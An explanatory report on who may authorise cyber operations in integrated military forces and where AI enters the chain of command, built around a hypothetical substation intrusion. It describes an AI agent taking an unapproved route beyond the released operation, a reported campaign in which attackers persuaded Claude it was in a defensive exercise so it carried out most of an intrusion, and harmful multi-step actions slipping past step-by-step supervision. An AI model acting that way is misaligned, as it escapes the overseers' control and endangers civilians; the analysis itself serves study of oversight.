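# Command, escalation and attribution when AI systems operate within integrated cyber and conventional forces

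## How cyber operations and AI systems fit into a chain of command

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, alter or destroy an opponent's systems or data. A kinetic operation uses physical force, such as a missile strike. Armed forces long kept their cyber and kinetic personnel apart. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) describes how American doctrine now directs commanders to combine the two kinds of operation in every domain of war. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began with such a combination. Hours before the troops moved, a cyber operation disabled modems of Viasat, an American satellite company that connected much of Ukraine to the internet. An integrated force plans and times cyber and kinetic operations together under one commander.

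In an integrated cyber and conventional force, orders pass down a chain of command from a political leader to the soldiers or operators who act. How that chain works affects whether a government can keep a conflict within the limits it has chosen, and whether its opponent can tell who attacked and on whose order. AI systems, especially language models, can take over work at several points along the chain. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they can write reports, plans and computer code.

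In a hypothetical limited conflict between two states, one side's task force (a temporary force under a single commander) must fly part of a brigade past a hostile coast at night. A coastal radar would detect the helicopters, so the task force needs it disabled for twenty minutes. A missile would destroy the radar. Jamming, which floods the receiver with radio noise, would blind it for as long as the jammer transmits. A cyber team could instead break into the control system of the electricity substation that feeds the radar and open a breaker to cut the power. But the same substation feeds a hospital and an early-warning site whose sensors detect incoming missiles, including nuclear ones. Strategists use the term "entanglement" for the sharing of networks, sensors or power supplies between conventional and nuclear forces or between military and civilian users, and this substation involves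 both kinds.

### The path of an order

States divide the work differently. The American arrangement is among the most fully documented in public, notably in *JP 3-12*, the cyberspace operations doctrine that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published in 2018. Only holders of a Defense Department access card can open the edition that replaced it in December 2022, but DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023) quotes from a copy.

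In the radar case, the order starts with the president, who approves the operation along the coast and decides what it must not turn into. The defence minister (in the United States, the secretary of defense) turns this decision into a formal order with objectives and rules of engagement, which set out when and against what the force may act. The regional command, which directs forces in that area, makes a campaign plan. The task force receives responsibility for the coast, and the brigade, some 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, receives a landing zone and time.

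An officer near the bottom of the chain of command notices an enemy radar and reports it up the chain. The task force's land commander nominates the radar as a target. A targeting staff then works out what it is, what it does for the enemy and whether losing it would serve the commander's objective. A missile crew needs the radar's coordinates. For a cyber intrusion, the target folder under *JP 3-12* should also include the radar's hardware and software configuration and its network addresses.

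A military lawyer then checks that the person giving the order has the authority to give it, and that the attack would satisfy the law of war's requirements of military necessity, distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality, and avoiding unnecessary suffering. The hospital matters at this point. American staffs separately estimate collateral effects, the incidental harm to civilians and their property, to see whether the operation stays within policy limits. An operation can pass this estimate and still fail the legal test of proportionality. The lawyer may not be very senior. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2017 exercise in which someone less than a year out of law school was, for three weeks, the only attorney advising a corps operations centre, including on cyber operations. They think large wars may make that normal.

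Someone must then weigh the attack's benefit against the intelligence that could be lost. If an intelligence service has been reading traffic inside the substation's network, opening the breaker may alert the opponent to the intrusion. American planners call this comparison intelligence gain/loss, and the doctrine requires it, as far as practicable, before an attack in foreign networks. A related check, deconfliction, is meant to avoid clashes with other operations, since an ally, another agency or another regional command may be using the same network.

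The last step is release authority, the right to give the final order that an operation go ahead. The task force commander may well already hold it for the missile under the rules of engagement, but he probably does not hold it for the intrusion. According to Bobenrieth and Watts, public sources place American approval of offensive cyber operations with the president, unless he has delegated specific operations to the secretary of defense. When US Cyber Command, the headquarters for American military cyber forces, lends a team to a regional commander in a crisis, it keeps operational control of the team. The regional commander can, when so directed, get tactical control, which covers the timing and tempo of the work. The commander on the spot may therefore be able to choose when the intrusion cuts the power without having the authority to approve the operation.

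### Why an intrusion is not a missile

Forces can store a missile until they need it, but an intrusion requires access, meaning enough of a foothold in the target's network to act there. According to both the 2018 and 2022 editions of the doctrine, building access "can often take significant time". If the network has no outside connection, someone may have to get physically close to it. The 2022 edition uses the term "expeditionary" for operations of this kind, in which cyber forces deploy on the ground, at sea or in the air.

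Access can also be lost quickly. Developers build a cyber tool on assumptions about its target, which can be as specific as the version of a program or the serial number of a piece of hardware. Josefsson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Mission Command when waging cyber operations* that a software update can completely change the digital landscape, a kind of change that has no counterpart on land or at sea. If the electricity company updates its control software on Tuesday night, Wednesday's plan may no longer work, and the task force may not find out until the breaker fails to open.

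Military units and intelligence services also often share the same access to a network. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts the Defense Department's military, intelligence and ordinary business activities in computer networks as cyberspace operations. Intelligence gathering and attacks use the same techniques to get into a network. But access that lets an intelligence service read a substation's data may not let anyone operate its switches, so the service's presence in the network does not guarantee that an attack is ready.

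Planners can draw a missile's blast radius on a map, but *JP 3-12* warns that effects in a network may cascade down to systems that depend on the target, across to its peers or up to higher-level systems, sometimes along links the planner did not know about. In the radar case, one such link runs to the early-warning site.

Despite these drawbacks, opening a breaker to shut down a radar has the advantage that the team can close it again. In the doctrine's terms, this is an operator-reversible effect, and the Joint Chiefs say such effects may carry less risk of discovery or retaliation. The radar comes back on after twenty minutes, perhaps with nobody dead and nobody sure that there was an attack. A missile strike cannot achieve this, but jamming can to some extent, though radar crews tend to notice it.

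Sources disagree about how much these differences should change the way a commander works. *The Joint Force Commander's Guide to Cyberspace Operations* (Williams, 2014) argued that the existing targeting cycle (set objectives, develop targets, match a weapon to each, act, assess the result) can include cyber operations with few adjustments. Four years later, the Joint Chiefs agreed that the cycle applies in general, but they added a review and approval process for certain cyber missions that has no equivalent elsewhere. They also judged that, in most situations, fleeting targets are difficult to engage through a network. Both positions seem right but incomplete. The steps used for missile strikes also apply to intrusions, but intrusions mostly can't be carried out as quickly, which matters when they must fit the timetable of a conventional operation such as a helicopter flight.

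### Mission command and delegation

In mission command, the superior states the aim and the subordinate chooses how to reach it. Josefsson and colleagues trace the method to the Prussian army's reforms after Napoleon beat it at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. A mission order gives the task, its purpose, the resources and only the necessary rules. In their account, the method depends on trust, a clear statement of intent, initiative and a common understanding of doctrine. Subordinates are also expected to depart from the plan when it no longer serves the aim.

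A mission order might require that the radar not detect the helicopters between 02:10 and 02:30. The subordinate then chooses between the missile, the jammer and the substation, and most of the danger in the example comes from that choice.

Delegation means passing release authority to a lower level of command. It is distinct from mission command. A brigade commander may have complete freedom of method in everything else and still need the capital's approval before anyone acts against the substation. Pre-delegation is delegation made in advance that takes effect under stated conditions. The American doctrine of 2018 already provides for something close to it in the defence of the military's own networks, where commanders may need "preplanned and preauthorized actions" that people or machines carry out when particular triggers occur. Opening a breaker in another country is a much bigger step,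 and the main positions differ on whether anyone below the capital should be able to order it.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. According to the RAND Corporation's study *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), the thresholds exist in the minds of the participants and may differ between the two sides. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target for the first time in the conflict, purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took this for a major escalation.

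The RAND study sorts escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. If the president approves the missile knowing that it will be the first strike on the opponent's mainland, the escalation is deliberate.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something that it did not expect the opponent to see as escalation. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote the classic analysis in the 1980s, when he studied how NATO would fight a conventional war in Europe. NATO would suppress Soviet air-defence radars and attack missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. To Moscow, these acts could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike, because they would cripple early warning and reduce the Soviet ability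 to retaliate. Soviet leaders might then feel pressed to use nuclear weapons while they still could. The substation example shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since the task force wants to switch off one radar but the opponent's leaders learn that an early-warning site has gone offline.

Escalation is accidental when the leadership did not intend the act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities. Accidental escalation can result from malfunctions, navigation errors, or units that misunderstand or ignore their orders. It would also include cases where the code in the substation spreads to the next district through a programming fault, or where the cyber team opens the breaker before anyone has released the operation.

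Although real events often mix the types of escalation, distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ. Threats can deter an opponent from deliberate escalation, but not from inadvertent escalation, where nobody realises that there is a choice to make. The remedy there is a better understanding of how the other side will interpret an act. Accidents mostly begin at the front line, and the remedies are reliable equipment, training and clear orders.

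### Three questions about who did it

Attributing an attack means identifying the machines, the organisation and the authority behind it. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, George, working from a keyboard in Greece, takes over an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. Over dinner, a Russian intelligence officer had told the head of the group, a close friend, that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble. Neither of them mentioned computers. Investigators may be able to trace the attack through the machines from California to Greece, but those machines hold no record of the dinner conversation.

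When the suspect is an armed force, the operator's name matters less than the unit or service he works for. Lin puts one question at the start of any investigation, which is whether the fault was malicious at all. Substations, for example, sometimes trip by themselves. Investigators then ask which machine was used, which organisation was responsible, and on whose authority it acted. When a missile destroys a radar, there is no doubt that the damage was malicious, and the missile's flight path usually points to the force that fired it. But the wreckage would not show whether the president approved the strike or a task force commander decided on it alone. Authority is hard to establish from outside for any weapon, but with an intrusion the machine and the organisation may be in doubt as well.

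### Where AI can enter

Suppose the task force's intelligence staff hold four thousand pages on the coast, including intercepted messages, satellite reports and the electricity company's wiring diagrams. A language model can summarize them in two pages. If the summary omits the line about the early-warning site, the legal review, the intelligence comparison and the release decision will all go ahead without that information. Each officer could then approve the wrong thing despite doing the job properly.

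A model can also draft the options, for example by setting out the missile, the jamming and the intrusion side by side, estimating the harm from each and ranking them. Software that summarises information or proposes options while a person decides is called a decision-support system. The known hazard with such systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can easily happen when the person deciding is tired and the options are already ranked.

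The last place AI can be used is in the intrusion itself. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. Inside the substation's network, the agent may find that the breaker does not respond and try another route, such as through the control centre that serves the whole district. A human operator who met the same obstacle might stop and telephone his commander. Unless its designers have built in such a stop, the agent carries on, and the operation then differs somewhat from the one somebody released.

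Josefsson and colleagues explicitly assumed that only humans command, and adopted a definition of command as an expression of human will. Under that definition, an AI agent cannot hold a command. But an agent with an aim and a free choice of method fills a role reserved for trusted subordinates under mission command.

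## Who may order a cyber attack, and where AI is already used

In the radar case, the task force commander could probably order the missile himself but would need the capital's approval for the intrusion. Most states seem to divide authority in about the same way. Bobenrieth and Watts find that governments generally reserve approval of offensive cyber operations for their highest levels, and some of those governments also want cyber operations in every military plan. A state decides separately how closely its cyber and conventional forces plan together and how far down the chain of command release authority goes. It can change one a great deal and the other little, as the United States has done since 2012.

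### American approval rules since 2012

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and it was secret until Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked it the following year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, which included loss of life, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Cutting the power to a hospital and an early-warning site would have needed that approval on almost any reading. Other departments could raise objections before a proposal reached the president. The head of a department could act against an imminent or ongoing attack without the president's approval if there was no time to get it.

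In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is still secret, and the usual public source for its content is a March 2020 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel. Ney said the memorandum lets the president delegate defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations. The president can therefore set the limits in advance and leave the individual decision to the secretary.

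Congress changed the law in the same year to class secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. This meant they did not count as covert action, which requires the president to sign a written finding first. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, still dates the Pentagon's present posture to that change (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026).

The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. The trade outlet CyberScoop reported in March that officials were considering whether to scale back the Pentagon's authority, and in November that the revised version would leave most of it in place. The revision is also secret. On the public record, release authority for offensive operations has moved down one level in fourteen years, from the president to the secretary of defense, and only for operations the president has chosen to delegate, though secret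 orders may go further.

### What lower commanders may do

The pressure to delegate further comes mostly from the way the US Army expects to fight. In Iraq and Afghanistan it used large, fixed headquarters, where hundreds of staff could review a proposal in turn. Bobenrieth and Watts explain that such headquarters would not survive against an enemy with good sensors and long-range missiles, because the enemy could find them by their heavy radio and electronic emissions. New doctrine therefore calls for commanders to split their headquarters into small groups, spread them out and keep them moving. Small groups have fewer specialists, and in a major war their links to higher command will often fail, so a commander who needs the secretary of defense's approval may be unable to request it.

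These commanders must also do more under American doctrine. Multi-domain operations, the US Army's current concept for large wars, combines land, air, sea, space and cyber forces in a single plan. The Army's November 2023 publication *Information* directs forces to attack the enemy's data and networks with every relevant capability and to be "offensively oriented".

Although the doctrine tells brigade commanders to attack networks, the same publication does not clearly give brigades or smaller units their own authority for cyber operations. It says commanders will often need approval through several levels of higher headquarters. An older guide on combining different kinds of attack advises them to "be prepared to spend time gaining authorities".

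Bobenrieth and Watts expect this to change in a large war. They note that the standing rules of engagement already contain a procedure for requesting such authority, and that military lawyers use it routinely. Their finding about brigades covers only public doctrine, and their forecast is untested, because no army with large cyber forces has yet had to fight an equal from scattered headquarters while its own links to the capital were cut. Ukraine comes closest, but its government hasn't published its approval rules.

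They also point out that a brigade's lawyer would have little guidance, a problem that more delegation would make worse. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual has more than 1,200 pages, but its cyber chapter has only fifteen. Operational doctrine uses the word "attack" for jamming, slowing or blocking a system as well as for destroying it. The law of war defines the word more narrowly, and an attack in that sense triggers particular duties towards civilians. Someone at the brigade would have to decide whether a twenty-minute power cut is legally an attack, perhaps at night and without a specialist to call.

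The U.S. Army has spent about a decade moving cyber expertise towards the front. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's part of the American cyber forces, commissioned a RAND study (2017) on how to support corps and smaller units. C4ISRNET's *What new cyber teams taught an infantry unit* (2018) describes the Army's third annual Cyber Blitz experiment, which brought cyber, electronic warfare and information specialists to an infantry brigade. The U.S. Army's *Army Cyber Command leaders outline Theater Information Detachment concept* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the Army was setting up three detachments for this work at the level of a theatre, or whole region of operations.

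The authority to order cyber attacks doesn't seem to have moved with the specialists. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, marines and soldiers at the front detect hostile activity in networks but have no authority to act until a much larger command steps in. Another essay in the magazine places most operational cyber planning at Cyber Command or at joint force headquarters. The Army's newest guidance, published on 7 October 2026, is consistent with this. As summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), it assigns close combat to divisions and below, but "lethal and nonlethal fires at range" to divisions and above. If nonlethal fires include cyber operations, as they normally do in American doctrine, brigades still don't direct them.

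### The Pentagon strategy that was due in September 2026

A new cyber strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could have settled some of this. It would be the first since 2023. According to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, three people familiar with the plan expected it in the second week of September 2026, though two warned that the date might slip.

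There is no public sign that the Pentagon released its cyber strategy. Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), published in late November, lists many of the administration's achievements in cybersecurity, including the White House's cyber strategy of March 2026, but mentions no Pentagon strategy. This is weak evidence, since a list of a president's achievements might easily leave out a departmental document.

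Officials described the strategy in some detail beforehand, focusing almost entirely on integration. Defense One lists three priorities: building cyber capabilities into every domain of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the cyber forces. A job advertisement by the contractor Parsons mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that earlier strategies were aimed mainly at cyber specialists, but Sutton wanted this one to apply to commanders in the other domains too. AFCEA's *Cyber Talent a Priority for the Department of War* (2026) reports that she told a conference in Baltimore that cyberspace could no longer be "a separate operational silo".

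None of these previews mentions passing release authority to lower commanders. If anything, Sutton's remarks in September suggest the opposite. According to Otto, she described her single priority as a larger set of capabilities "for the secretary and the president", the two people who already hold the authority. According to a public summary of the plan presented to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the accompanying reform, Cyber Command 2.0, concerns how the department builds and develops its cyber forces.

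Sutton also said that commanders ask for far more cyber operations than the force can supply. This is a reason to keep control in the capital, apart from any concern about escalation. If there are only a few trained teams and each intrusion takes a long time to prepare, someone who can see the needs of every theatre has to decide where the teams go. Full legal authority would not help a brigade that had no access to the substation.

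American officials cite recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples of integration, but the Venezuelan case is less clear than they suggest. Trump and others said a cyber operation caused power cuts during the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Experts told CyberScoop that a cyber operation may have contributed, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the power cuts by themselves. When a force combines cyber and physical attacks well, outsiders may not be able to tell which caused a particular effect.

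### Private firms under the August 2026 memorandum

The United States has delegated more freely outside the armed forces. On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with vetted American companies taking part. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), two executive directors run the programme, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the secretary of homeland security. They must coordinate with each other and approve every operation in writing, but neither the president nor a cabinet member needs to sign.

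The memorandum allows covert surveillance and operations that disrupt or destroy systems, data and the physical infrastructure that the systems control. It forbids any operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The target must be a foreign group that commits crimes through computer networks and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one.

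This last condition is weaker than it looks, because the directors are to presume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Such intelligence is hard to get when a state uses criminals and contractors for its own purposes, as some do. If the presumption were wrong, the United States would have attacked an arm of another state on the signatures of two officials outside the military chain of command.

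The companies' role isn't settled. Mayer Brown notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that companies might find targets and build tools while federal employees carry out the intrusion. Trump gave the directors sixty days to write operating procedures, including rules to keep these operations from interfering with those of other departments. Defense One saw the same risk of interference between the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense Departments. The White House strategy of March first raised the idea of using companies to disrupt hostile networks. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* called the idea quite controversial and pointed out that such private hacking was illegal. The memorandum addresses that objection by placing every operation under the federal government's own legal powers.

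### Other armed forces

Few other governments have published much about how they approve cyber attacks. Their doctrine on integrating cyber and conventional operations is easier to find, partly because many of them learned from the same example. *Warfighting in Cyberspace* (Rovner, 2021) traces the idea to the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces opened with strikes on Iraqi intelligence and command systems so that Iraq could not organise a defence. Foreign armies studied this closely. By one American general's count, more than twenty states have created organisations to integrate cyber operations into conventional planning.

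**China.** The 2001 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, an influential People's Liberation Army text, held that precision strikes at the start of a war could "paralyze the enemy in one stroke". Rovner reports that a later version adds the suppression of enemy information systems and the protection of China's own. The Strategic Support Force combined China's space, cyber and electronic warfare units from the end of 2015 until April 2024, when China replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs military networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The reform removed a layer between the top leadership and the cyber units, which suggests tighter central control, although China has published no approval rules that would confirm it. China's civilian security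 services also run intrusions and hire contractors for some of them.

**Russia.** The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has carried out many of the country's best-known disruptive cyber operations, including those against Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016. Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence who must approve such operations. Russian strategists want them to disorient an opponent before a war and damage its command systems during it. Rovner judged the results in Georgia and Ukraine mixed, but he wrote before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Viasat operation.

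**Iran.** The Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry both conduct cyber operations, often through front groups that pose as independent activists. The Guards' ground forces are decentralised, so provincial commands can keep fighting without contact with Tehran, and the war of 2026 tested this system. It is not publicly known whether the Guards' cyber units have similar freedom, and the ground forces' system alone is not enough evidence that they do.

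**Britain.** The armed forces and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, jointly run the National Cyber Force, and ministers approve its operations. In Rovner's summary, British Army doctrine treats combining cyber and kinetic operations as a way to achieve surprise and control the pace of a conflict. In 2025 the government announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to bring together military work in the two fields.

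NATO has no offensive cyber force. Members can offer to produce a cyber effect for a NATO commander, but they keep control of the operation and need not tell the commander how they carry it out. Bobenrieth and Watts report that members could not agree on when a cyber operation legally counts as an attack, so they left the issue out of a recent joint publication.

**India.** In August 2025 India's armed forces released a declassified joint doctrine for cyberspace operations. It calls for offensive and defensive capabilities and for coordinated operations by the army, navy and air force. The official announcement did not identify who can approve attacks.

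| Force | Who approves an offensive operation | Who carries it out | Lowest level publicly known to have its own authority | Tie to other arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President, or secretary of defense where the president has delegated | Cyber Command and its teams | Secretary of defense | Close in doctrine, with some recent practice |
| China | Not public; cyber units answer to the Central Military Commission | Cyberspace Force; also civilian services and contractors | Not public | Close in doctrine, untested in a major war |
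| Russia | Not public | Largely the GRU | Not public | Partial, with mixed results |
| Iran | Not public | Revolutionary Guards, intelligence ministry, front groups | Not public | Apparently loose |
| Britain | Ministers | National Cyber Force | Ministers | Moderate and growing |
| NATO | The member government that offers the operation | That member's own force | Member governments | Joint planning, national execution |
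| India | Not public | Defence Cyber Agency and the three services | Not public | A stated aim since 2025 |

The United States ranks first in integrating cyber and conventional forces because it has both the doctrine and some practice. China's doctrine is about as ambitious. Britain and Russia come next, in an order that is hard to settle, followed by NATO and India, with Iran probably last. Only the United States, Britain and NATO can be ranked by how far they delegate authority to order cyber attacks. They differ little, and all three keep that authority near the top of government. The American secretary of defense is only slightly below the president. NATO's commander ranks lower than the American and British decision-makers and has no authority of his own to delegate.

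Integration with conventional forces and the delegation of release authority clearly don't move together. Between 2012 and 2026 the United States went from keeping its cyber forces apart to writing them into every commander's plans, but release authority moved down by only one office. The operations against criminals in the August memorandum have no tie to land, air or sea forces, yet two departmental officials can approve them. No force in the public record combines close integration with authority at brigade level, which is the arrangement some American officers want. Evidence about it therefore has to come from exercises, other kinds of weapon and argument.

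### AI at headquarters

In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy meant to make the American armed forces "AI-first". One of its main projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to executing a strike. That range includes most of the steps that the radar proposal has to pass through.

The best-known system in service is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to find objects in drone video. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and helps staff review targets and match them with weapons. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters in 2025. Maven is a decision-support system in the sense used here because a person still approves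 the strike. But it can affect what that person sees and how many targets arrive in an hour, and such systems make mistakes.

Less is known about China. Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare for years, and procurement notices show interest in language models, but neither shows what units use in operations. The firmest evidence comes from an intrusion campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it assessed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Burak Oktenli recounts in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point how the attackers persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the intrusion, from finding weaknesses to stealing passwords, and people stepped in at only a handful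 of points. The campaign shows that a state-linked group has been willing to leave most of an intrusion to an AI agent, but the identification of the group is Anthropic's own and does not establish whether the armed forces were involved.

### AI agents in Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command began using AI agents in April 2026 with a unit called Task Force Lexington, which built them for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, the person who studies a target network and works out how to get in and what to do there. By October the command had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, with AI agents in its roles. The command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference on 12 October that it was applying the agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according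 to MeriTalk (2026).

Eubank also said that all of this work currently has a human in the loop. For each task, his staff ask whether an agent may do it alone or a person should still check it. They watch the agents, retrain them when necessary and gradually give them more freedom. The command makes these decisions daily and weekly, inside its own headquarters.

Eubank's description does not make clear which meaning of "human in the loop" applies. He said that each team of agents checks in with its human team every day and that people check the agents' work. A daily check may be enough for an agent that sorts data, but with an agent inside the substation's network, a person would make the decision only if their approval were required before the breaker opened. The public account comes entirely from the programme's commander, speaking at a conference where the Army presents its plans to industry.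 It gives no error rates and no example of an agent being refused a task it asked for.

This arrangement also differs from the approval rules for operations, under which the president and the secretary of defense decide whether an attack may go ahead. Here a general's staff decide how much of the work an agent may do unsupervised. Their decision formally leaves release authority unchanged, but in practice it affects that authority whenever an unsupervised agent departs from the approved operation, as in the substation example.

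The Army is going further in defence with Project Griffin, which is to produce software that detects intruders on Army networks and acts against them without waiting for an operator. More than a hundred companies applied, and the Army chose two. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described the response as autonomous "within prescribed parameters of a human operator". This is pre-delegation to a machine, which American doctrine already allows on the military's own networks. The risk of escalation is lower when the action stays on those networks. It would rise if a future version could pursue intruders into the foreign networks they came from.

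Other parts of the American cyber forces are moving in the same direction. At a conference in September, Sutton praised Cyber Command's operational teams for adopting AI quickly and creatively, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent*. Defense One reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to "all the models" from the leading developers, and that some of these models can find software vulnerabilities and automate parts of an operation.

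### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to cyber capabilities. The first edition, in 2012, excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace systems, and the January 2023 edition keeps the exclusion. For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain new weapons. It would cover a missile that chose which radar to destroy, but not a cyber agent that chose its own route to the radar's power supply.

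An operation that uses the agent still needs approval from the president or the secretary of defense, and the law of war applies whatever the means. Commanders can also add their own conditions, as Eubank's staff do. The exclusion removes only the requirement that designers build the system so that people can exercise judgment over it, and the senior review that would check whether they had.

Oktenli doubts that the requirement achieves much even for the weapons it covers, because it "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". If a system acts by default while a person watches, the person hasn't decided on anything it finishes before they can react. Oktenli also points out that a harmful operation can consist of many small steps, each of which looks permissible. An agent in the substation might read a configuration file, log in to a second machine and test a command. A supervisor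 who approved each step separately could miss that together they lead to the early-warning site.

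## Three views on who should hold the authority

Some officers think it is backwards to require a task force commander to get the capital's approval to open a breaker but not to fire a missile, because the missile will kill people and the power cut may not. Scholars who study nuclear weapons tend to think this arrangement is right, because the breaker also feeds an early-warning site. Other scholars' work on how cyber conflicts usually go suggests that both camps pay too much attention to the commander's rank and too little to what the operation does.

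### Delegation to commanders in the field

The case for delegating authority starts with the opportunities lost while waiting for approval. In *The Things that Bedevil U.S. Cyber Power*, Edwards (2025) draws on his service as a cyber officer with a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific. He writes that marines were ready several times to strike back at an adversary in the network but were ordered to hold. By the time their reports had gone up the chain of command, the adversary had often left. Edwards thinks Cyber Command wanted more experienced operators to do the work, but he points out that many of these marines had already served on national missions at Fort Meade, where Cyber Command is based. He doesn't give dates or the number of cases, so it's hard to tell how much the delays mattered.

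McGraw (2015), in *Beyond Mission Command*, considers a large war in which the enemy has cut the link to higher command. Cyber teams in the region might still reach the enemy's networks, and might even help restore the link, but only if someone had given them the authority beforehand. Bass and Shives (2026), in *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare*, propose that small, scattered units use the link less even when it works, because heavy traffic reveals their position. These units would act on the commander's intent.

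Suppose at 01:30 the radar crew switches to a second power line from a different substation. The cyber team has access to that substation too, but the capital approved an attack only on the first. The helicopters leave in twenty minutes. If the commander has delegated authority, he consults his own lawyer and intelligence officer and then decides. Under the present American rules, he probably cancels the flight, relies on the jammer or fires the missile.

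In *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities*, Carvelli (2018), then a US Army major, worries that commanders will resort to physical force because it is quicker to approve. He compares two ways to get the same result, bombing a building and releasing a virus on a router. A commander can approve the bomb in minutes, but approval for the virus takes hours or days, so a commander in a hurry chooses the bomb before anyone has properly compared the two. If this is right, keeping cyber authority at the top makes the fighting more violent than it needs to be. Carvelli's evidence is a scenario, not a set of cases, although he also quotes Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command, who said in 2017 that cyber was in some cases harder to use than force.

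Edwards also sees no reason to trust commanders less with effects that only disrupt than with the artillery and air strikes they can already call in, guided by rules of engagement and legal advisers. His argument is persuasive about commanders' character and judgment but weaker about the information they have. An artillery officer can see on a map what stands near his target, but the brigade's map does not show that the substation also feeds an early-warning site.

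Carvelli accepts that nobody can fully predict what a cyber attack will do, and his proposal is an attempt to live with that. National leaders would delegate, but only for attacks whose effects the attacker can undo. They would approve four types in advance:

- A denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic until it fails, and the server recovers when the flood stops.
- A cryptographic attack encrypts important programs with a key that only the attacker holds. The attacker decrypts them later.
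- An obfuscating attack scrambles software and data in an order known only to the attacker, who can put them back.
- Resource deception makes the opponent believe that something is damaged when it isn't.

The twenty-minute power cut is in keeping with this list. Resource deception might suit the situation even better, since a false fault alarm could lead the crew to switch off the radar themselves, without cutting power to the hospital and the early-warning site.

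Reversing a cyberattack restores the machine but does not undo the harm people suffered while it was off. Closing the breaker at 02:30 does not bring back a patient who died at 02:20. Carvelli's own example has the same weakness. He imagines American forces encrypting the software of North Korea's two oil refineries, which would disrupt the supply of fuel to the army and to farms, and later decrypting it. Decryption would let the refineries restart but would not recover a harvest lost to the fuel shortage.

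He also argues that if an attack unexpectedly reached nuclear command systems, the opponent could restore them. The opponent could not do so after a cryptographic attack, because the attacker has the key. Its leaders also would not know, in the minutes that mattered, that the damage was temporary. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* points out that reversible attacks on command systems are likely to tempt both sides early in a crisis, because each side can use them to show that it is willing to run risks without the public noticing the attacks. A rule that allowed any reversible attack would make some of the most dangerous operations easier to order.

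McGraw and Edwards would instead model the limits on the measures that coordinate artillery fire, which commanders draw on a map. Any unit may fire beyond one kind of line without asking its neighbours, but nobody may fire into a no-fire area without permission from the headquarters that drew it. In 2015, McGraw proposed cyber versions that would let a regional commander act on his own as long as the effects stayed in his region or he had coordinated them with the neighbouring command. Edwards made the same comparison ten years later, but would keep strategic operations under strict central oversight.

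In the radar case, the capital might open the coastal radar's own network to the task force and put everything connected to early warning off limits. This seems to me the delegators' best idea, because it passes down knowledge along with authority.

 

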